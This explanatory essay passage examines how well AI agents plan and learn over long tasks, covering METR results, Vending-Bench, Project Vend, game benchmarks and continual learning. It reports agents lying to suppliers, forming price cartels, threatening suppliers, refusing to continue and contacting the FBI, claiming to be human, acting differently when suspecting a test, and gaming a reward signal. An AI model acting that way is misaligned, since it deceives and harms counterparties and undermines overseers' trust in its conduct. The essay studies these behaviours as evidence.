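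These results make it hard to use METR's chart to predict when AI will replace office workers. They also don't show that agents can't plan. An agent may fail at a colleague's request because it doesn't know what the colleague wants or how the company's systems fit together, and a better planner with the same information might fail too. In METR's test of Mythos 5, the model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and on an open-ended research problem it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. Choosing what to aim for is part of planning, so those choices are better evidence of a planning weakness than a failed programming task would be. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

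### Open problems in mathematics

Some of what AI systems did in 2026 can't be measured in hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

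Mathematicians had worked on that conjecture for 35 years. Such a proof depends on choosing intermediate results that will be useful later, often long before it is clear whether the whole argument will work. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only produce a plausible next step. The proof also fits METR's expectation that time horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in mathematics but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs.

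The usual reply is that mathematics and programming give quick and certain feedback. During training, a program can mark millions of attempts without human help, which gives reinforcement learning a reliable signal. While the agent is working, a failed test or a rejected proof step reveals a mistake before the agent builds on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks which are harder to check may not have seen the same acceleration.

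Failure also matters less when feedback is certain. Earlier in October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is an excellent rate for open problems, since the failed attempts harm nobody. An accountant or a site manager who succeeded that rarely would be useless, even if the successes were brilliant.

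The reply explains much of where agents do well, but it doesn't show that they succeed without planning. A proof checker can reject a bad step without suggesting a good one, and every step in a long proof can be valid without bringing the proof closer to its conclusion, so the model still has to find a good direction. We can't infer from mathematics whether a model would find one where nothing rejects the bad steps, as when a manager chooses which product to develop and learns two years later that it was the wrong one.

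METR's November results include a small test of this, in which models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to the same summary, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So models are improving at this kind of work too, though how fast is hard to say. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because someone has to judge every result by hand.

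## Pursuing one goal in simulated businesses and games

A program can check the result of each METR task, but a shop owner makes hundreds of small decisions and often learns only weeks later whether they were good. Several tests put agents in this position, mostly with simulated businesses or long games.

### Vending-Bench

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. *Vending-Bench* uses a business in which each task is easy, so failures should mostly come from the length of the job. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them an order with a delivery address and an account number, and waits a few days for the goods. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, follows its instructions to stock the machine, set prices and collect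 the cash.

GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. It also gives every product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a figure for how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Sales then vary with the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

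A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs use about 25 million tokens, but the model's input includes only the latest 30,000 at each step. The agent can save other information in a notepad or in two databases. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task worked on it for five hours.

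| | Average score | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the 30,000 tokens were full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

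Sonnet's average was far above the human's score, though the human completed only 67 simulated days. In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's stock and average sales and detected that weekends were busier, a pattern the human never noticed. In another run, it sold nothing. Four of the nine models tested finished with an average of less than the $500 they started with.

Most breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, though they might come later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when its account was still charged the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. It refused to continue, though it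 still had $476. Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

The first error in these runs was a misreading. The planning failed only afterwards, when the agent didn't look for a simple explanation or check the stock again. The worst run by o3-mini began with the same misreading. The model first looked for someone who could sort out the delivery, but later it typed the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, for about 1,300 messages. This looks a lot like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a model whose record is full of mistakes makes more of them. Recovery was rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash started selling again more than 800 messages after giving up, when it noticed that a delivery email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine.

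Other mistakes were more clearly failures of planning. In its highest-scoring run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had plenty in storage. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person did but priced them too low. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

The breakdowns generally didn't coincide with the context window filling. Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after that point on average, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. GPT-4o mini also did worse with more text in its context window. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't fully explain the breakdowns. Forgetting could still explain some of the later failures, though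 not errors such as misreading the delivery date in a recent email. In a full window, each new message pushes out an old one, and the agents made poor use of their notes. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never looked one up.

### A simulated year

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders than in the earlier version. The balances below are averages of five or six runs, mostly rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. They come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

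| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models now keep pursuing their goal. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. In early 2025, every model eventually stopped selling. Better note-taking tools probably account for some of the change, but Grok 4.3 had a $35 balance under the same rules, so most of the improvement must come from the models. A year of decisions by GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in model fees, so price is hardly an obstacle.

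The agents are still not very good at the business itself. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. That figure is calculated, and no person has earned it. If it is about right, the top models are persistent enough but fall short in analysis, such as working out which products to sell and at what price. A final balance can't confirm this. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending operations at several sites, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

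Scores are also harder to interpret when a model recognises the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity and a reference price. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and doubted that the companies it dealt with were real. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may therefore reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test as much as how it would run a shop.

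High scores can also mislead, because an agent can raise its balance through conduct that would get a real company into trouble. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers by that standard, and it kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. In a version where several agents compete at one location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. The simulation ends after a year, so a later lawsuit or ruined reputation would not lower an agent's score.

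### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also set up a real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge. It could take notes, search the web and message customers over Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

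Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it handed out discounts indiscriminately, gave too many items away, and quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking them. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although it saw clear ways to fix most of the failures.

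*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, says the business did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model, and Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse websites, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Because the models and tools changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

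A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights Cash and Claudius spent hours exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A separate agent for custom clothing worked better, perhaps because its job was clearly different from Claudius's.

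The remaining failures had more to do with gullibility and poor judgement than with planning. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that another employee had won the job of chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed future price until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters, who later took over a machine, also found ways to get things free.

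Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, longer plans would not have saved much money. An agent could do well on Vending-Bench 2, where suppliers cheat in fairly predictable ways, and still lose its stock to an inventive customer. These models are more than a year old, and later ones may be harder to fool. The shop also needed people to deliver goods, fill shelves and get the agents out of awkward situations. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at seven real machines, where agents make all the business decisions and can pay Andon Labs for help with physical work. Success there would show that an agent can do the manager's work when a person is available for the rest.

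### Pokémon and Earthborne Rangers

Games also require many decisions in pursuit of a distant goal, and they usually contain nobody who can persuade the agent to give it up. In 2025 developers streamed language models playing early Pokémon games, in which the player explores a world, trains creatures and has to defeat eight gym leaders. On Anthropic's stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had screenshots, a place for notes and a tool for walking to a chosen spot, and it beat three of the leaders. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May with more help. The independent engineer Joel Zhang built software that gave it map information as text from the game's memory and included helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles.

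It's therefore hard to tell which model planned better. With a text map, a model doesn't have to read a crude image, which was a large part of Claude's difficulty. By providing the helpers, the developer had also already decided which problems needed separate thought. By 2026, the AI newsletter Latent Space counted Pokémon among the usual demonstrations when a model such as GPT-6 Astra came out.

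Epoch AI, a research organisation, picked a game that would avoid some of these problems. Earthborne Rangers is an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The part Epoch uses takes an experienced person two to four hours and has 21 objectives. In the standard version, an agent plays it ten times and keeps notes. Its final score is the higher of its last two, so it can use the first eight attempts purely to learn.

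Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that AI agents learned almost nothing, even over 30 attempts. The agents made two kinds of mistake, one of them tactical. Threats in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to threats and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight, often because they pursued objectives before dealing with the threats around them.

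The agents' other mistake was strategic, in that they mostly stuck to a few decks. The player builds a deck before each attempt, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, so it would have made sense to use the free attempts to try many. This is a failure of planning in the sense that Elicit's essay emphasises, which includes deciding what to find out. Poor memory also contributed. An outside audit described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. But when Epoch gave the agents an expert's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so better notes would not have been enough. A more explicit step-by-step guide later helped more.

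Newer models have surpassed these results. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without discovering its potential. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players bypass most of the tactics and strategy the test was meant to measure. Even so, the best models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch's trials, and occasionally match the top players.

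They have also started to learn from practice. In one set-up, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two. According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts were Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Progress has been similarly quick on another long card game, Slay the Spire, in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. Months before October 2026, the best models could barely beat it. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

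These gains are good evidence that language models can pursue a distant goal and improve their strategy along the way, but weaker evidence that they can run a company. An agent playing Earthborne Rangers gets eight practice runs under fixed rules, whereas a shop manager who orders too much stock for December can't replay the month, and by the following year the suppliers, prices and customers may have changed.

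## Memory and learning on the job

Some agents improved at Earthborne Rangers over ten attempts, with notes as their main lasting memory. Employees keep improving for months, often without writing anything down. People who think language models lack something essential most often cite this ability, called continual learning.

### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that language models are limited by their inability to learn on the job, in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help him write. These are short, text-only tasks that should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. His main complaint was that he had no way to improve them. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience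 liked, whereas a model started from the same point every time. None of these tasks requires much planning, so a model that planned perfectly would have the same problem.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

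Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath the essay that people probably learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He thought AI systems do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and need many more examples to learn the same thing. Both are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thought that a little more training would fix models' failures on Patel's podcast tasks, and that something else was limiting models in most useful work. Software agents at the time couldn't match a programmer given three hours, which is too little time to learn much on the job.

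In February 2026 Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the Dwarkesh Podcast. By then Patel rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips. Newer models had raised the score, but he still couldn't raise it by giving them feedback.

### The takeover test

A related argument concerns knowledge that exists only inside one project. Someone who builds a company or a large software system gradually learns who decides what, why an earlier design failed and which customer can't tolerate a delay. None of this is on the internet, so a model can't have learned it in training, and all of it has to fit into the context window. Some sceptics expect models to struggle more as more of these facts depend on one another. People take in such material more slowly than models do over a few minutes, but their understanding keeps deepening over months.

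The argument comes with a test in which Alice is halfway through a long task and her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable stranger. If Bob could carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice and a look at her notes, a language model may well be able to do the task, even if it takes months, because a model starting a new session is in Bob's position. If Bob would need half a year to catch up, good notes probably won't be enough for the model either.

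Translating a long manual passes the test, but looking after a difficult client for years probably doesn't. METR's tasks all pass it at the start because the people in its comparison are newcomers too.

However, the test is easy to apply too generously, because someone who already understands the whole task can see what Bob needs to know. The agent has to decide what to write down as it works, before it knows what will matter.

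### What fits in the context window

A model can learn from the material in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel noticed that after he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph became good. The effect disappears when the session ends.

Amodei thinks a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read that much. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a person would think about a million tokens in four working weeks and about six million in six months. A real job would fill the context window sooner, because the model also has to take in documents, messages and screens.

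Amodei told Patel that the only obstacles to much longer context windows are engineering problems. One of these is memory. To produce each token, a transformer draws on every earlier token in the window, so the software keeps a key-value cache, which holds a set of numbers for each of those tokens at each layer. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would need about 246 kilobytes per token, which is 246 gigabytes for a million tokens and nearly 25 terabytes for 100 million, all for a single conversation. Designers can shrink the cache, but it still grows with the length of the text.

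Models also tend to use a long context less well than a short one. Amodei suggests that this can happen when a developer trains a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle. One of OpenAI's tests hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to one of them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on those of up to a million, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. The newest models have largely overcome the problem when the task is to find a passage. Sceptics doubt that models can do the harder task of combining hundreds of passages that depend on one another.

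On whole tasks, a longer context sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In Epoch AI's board-game test, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its context at 250,000 tokens than when it let the window get nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better with the shorter context in the game, but better with the longer one on *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of day-long tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its EdgeBench score was 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The benefit seems to depend on the model and on how much of the older material still matters.

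### Summaries, notes and search

Developers call it compaction when a scaffold replaces the older text in a full context window with a summary. Patel says that he and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would work out an improvement to a program together, but after a compaction the agent would undo it because the summary left out the reason for the change.

Repeated summaries make this worse. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten of them.

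In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can avoid this chain of summaries by carrying notes from one context window to the next. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from the notes, such as a requirement or a test result. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature in September 2026 and planned to make it the default within weeks.

Searchable history solves the storage problem, but it helps only when something prompts the model to search. If an agent's notes don't mention that a customer complained about late deliveries, the agent won't search for the complaint before choosing a slower courier. An agent can also keep good records and ignore them, like the one in the first Vending-Bench that never reread its daily summaries.

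### Whether agents learn from what they keep

An agent's score can rise over many attempts because the agent is learning or because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. *EdgeBench* includes an experiment that separates these explanations. The 134 tasks in *EdgeBench* cover science, software, mathematical proofs, games and office work, and took experts 57 hours on average. The agent has at least 12 hours for each task. It can run its own tests and submit its work to a separate judge, which returns a score or comments. The model's weights never change.

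One experiment compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. When it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback, it averaged 43.0 points out of 100. When it made six separate two-hour attempts, with everything erased in between and only the best one counted, it averaged 36.1. The difference is good evidence that agents can use experience within a task, even though nothing in the network changes.

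Averaged over many tasks, the best score after t hours closely followed this curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. This is the type of curve METR fits to task lengths, reversed so that it rises.

*EdgeBench* offers an explanation for the shape. Suppose a task has many parts, and finishing one makes related parts easier. If x is the share finished so far, progress is proportional to x(1 − x). It is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to do. If each further level of difficulty also opens up a multiplied number of possibilities to search, progress depends on the logarithm of time. The resulting equation is

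dx / d(log t) = β · x(1 − x)

and its solution is the curve above. The explanation is plausible, but several other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well.

After the early stages, each doubling of time brings a smaller gain. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight.

Ordinary progress in models is making them learn faster during a task, without any new way of updating their weights. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which different models made similarly good first attempts and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, and the researchers estimate that the improvement doubles about every three months.

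But an agent that gets better at one analysis over twelve hours won't necessarily do the next one better. The Continual Learning Bench, which Snorkel AI publishes, tests this with series of related tasks, such as forecasting furniture sales for a chain of shops or playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Its main measure is

gain = score with memory − score of the same system without memory

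This avoids crediting a strong model for what it could already do. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* reports, in its summary of the results, that leaving the earlier tasks in the context window worked better than products designed to give agents a memory. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For models of that generation, at least, deciding what to store seems to have been harder than rereading everything.

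*The Agent's First Day* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, also found that they were poor at drawing general lessons from their experience. This seems to be changing, since several leading models besides Opus 5.5 now gain two or three objectives from practice in Earthborne Rangers. However, Epoch stopped running longer series of 18 games in September because the extra practice made so little difference, whereas a manager would expect an employee to keep improving after ten attempts at a difficult task.

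### Changing the weights after release

The other way to give a model lasting knowledge is to keep training it after release. The main difficulty is that training on something new can destroy old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show why learning a new task may erase an old one. Suppose the network does the old task correctly when w₁ + w₂ = 2, and both weights are 1. The new task requires w₁ = 3. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, so the sum becomes 4 and the network can no longer do the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would work for both tasks, but training didn't reach them because it corrected errors only on the new task.

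One remedy, called replay, mixes old examples with the new ones. In the small network, training on both tasks leads to 3 and −1. But replay requires keeping suitable old examples and paying to train on them again. Another remedy penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task. If L_new is the error on the new task and wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, training then minimises

L_new + λ · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

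where Fᵢ measures how important the weight was and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ and both Fᵢ equal to 1, and an error of (w₁ − 3)² on the new task, the small network ends up with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. It does neither task quite right. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which protects the old network but limits how much the system can learn.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks forgetting is "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sutton's confidence is based on ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that occasionally resets a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning. Preserving a network's ability to learn is a different problem from preventing it from forgetting what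 it has learned, so a demonstration on a large language model would be more persuasive.

At least one company already updates a model's weights repeatedly after release. Cursor does this with its own model, Composer, which it uses in its coding tool. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions and converts users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep the model's edits. Cursor trains Composer on these rewards, tests the new version for lost abilities and releases it, all in about five hours. In a comparison on real users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

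The method works, though the gains are modest, and it resembles one that Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in a comment on Patel's essay. He expected companies to start by giving models extra training on data from real work, first weekly and then daily. He also gave a 50% chance that models would learn as flexibly as Patel wants by the end of 2028.

However, it falls well short of Patel's editor. Cursor pools feedback from all its users, so one firm's corrections have little effect on what the model does for that firm. Jackson and colleagues are only exploring versions for particular organisations. They also report that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. A person can learn from a single remark by the boss, which is the difference in efficiency Greenblatt pointed out.

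Learning from users' reactions also creates odd incentives. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed and changed the rewards. An employer whose agent learned from one manager's approval would have a similar problem and much less data for detecting it.

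### ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent progress is in learning something unfamiliar within one session. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple two-dimensional games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set the human standard by having about 500 members of the public play and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

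ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. About five months after GPT-5.5 came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the standard set-up, the model can keep only the notes it writes between one move and the next. The adapted set-up also preserves the private reasoning behind each move and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

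OpenAI had investigated the effect in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the organisers' software deleted the model's reasoning after every action. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest moves. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many tokens.

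Astra's scores also depend on how much reasoning it is set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted set-up, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Even with no reasoning effort, the result rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so better handling of the conversation history probably accounts for much of the difference.

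ARC Prize now reports both scores. The standard set-up compares all models on the same terms, and the organisers believe a future AGI should succeed in it. The score from the adapted set-up is more relevant to an employer, since nobody would deliberately delete an agent's reasoning after every step. But the lower score from the standard set-up is still a useful warning, because a job that lasts for months will produce more text than any context window can hold, and the agent will then have to rely on its notes.

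Astra took good notes, though. It invented a compact shorthand for the state of each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3" for a planned move, and recorded the rules as it worked them out. With the adapted set-up and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. In a further experiment, ARC Prize's testers let it run code, and it built what amounts to a small world model of a maze game with guards. It wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened.

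Language models no longer seem to need a breakthrough to learn an unfamiliar set of rules in one session. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. A new employee also has to learn things that change, such as which manager has the final say when two disagree.

### Storing facts and building skill

Amodei thinks present methods may be enough without continual learning. He argues that training on a vast range of material gives a model broader knowledge than any employee has, and that the model can learn the rest in context. He cites programming as evidence, since some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves. He told Patel that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company.

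Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the code is a written memory of the project. Amodei replied that this supports his view, because if reading the code replaces six months of getting to know it, the human way of learning wasn't necessary. He would have an AI video editor study Patel's past edits, read what viewers say and question the staff.

How far this works depends on how much of what an employee learns can be recorded. The saxophone comparison overstates the problem for many jobs, because a beginner lacks the skill itself, while a model that can already edit competently mainly lacks knowledge of one employer's taste. A few hundred past edits could convey much of that. Notes can also hold skills if they are written as programs, as Astra's were. For example, a well-tested program for chasing unpaid invoices works just as well in later sessions.

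Patel's objection is stronger where nobody can write the rule down. An editor who has absorbed two years of small corrections may cut a scene correctly without being able to explain why. A model could reread all the corrections every time if they fit into its context window, but sceptics expect models to handle this kind of connected, unpublished material badly. Astra's ability to find the right passage among a million tokens doesn't settle whether a model could handle such material well.

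The two men also disagree about how soon models will learn on the job as people do. In February 2026 Amodei thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, and guessed that an AI editor as good as a human editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. In another essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, in December 2025, Patel had written that companies would probably release early versions of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. Cursor's frequent updates and the gains from practice in Epoch's game fit Patel's expectation of early versions. They don't show how soon human-level learning will follow, since even the longest runs in *EdgeBench* lasted only three days.

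## Training on long tasks, and the alternative designs proposed

Developers can also try to make a model better at long tasks before they release it, by having it practise them in training. Critics doubt that this will be enough. Some think long tasks give a model too little feedback to learn from. Others, the best known being LeCun, think a language model is the wrong kind of system.

### How agents practise

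To train an agent by reinforcement learning (RL), a developer builds an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a set of tests that the agent can't see. The model attempts the repair several times, and a program scores each attempt. A common method, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = score − average score of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Training makes every token in the successful attempts a little more likely and every token in the failed ones a little less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

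Suppose a successful attempt took a thousand steps. It succeeded because the agent reread an error message at step 212, but the agent also wasted 200 steps on an irrelevant file. Training reinforces both equally, because the score depends only on the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of attempts to solve it, describes it as the main bottleneck in training agents.

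The effects of wasted steps should cancel out over many attempts, since the steps appear about as often in failures as in successes. But longer attempts contain more of them, so it takes more attempts to cancel their effects, and each attempt uses more compute.

### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If p is the chance of passing, the average amount in bits is

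H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result yields 1 bit of information when the chance of success, p, is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when p is 1% or 99%, because the result is then easy to predict. Six-minute attempts can yield up to ten bits an hour, 100 times the rate of a ten-hour attempt, which yields at most one bit in total.

| Length of each attempt | Attempts in 1,000 hours | Most feedback if half succeed | Most feedback if 1% or 99% succeed |
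|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10,000 | 10,000 bits | 808 bits |
| 10 hours | 100 | 100 bits | 8 bits |
| A working month (160 hours) | 6 | 6 bits | half a bit |

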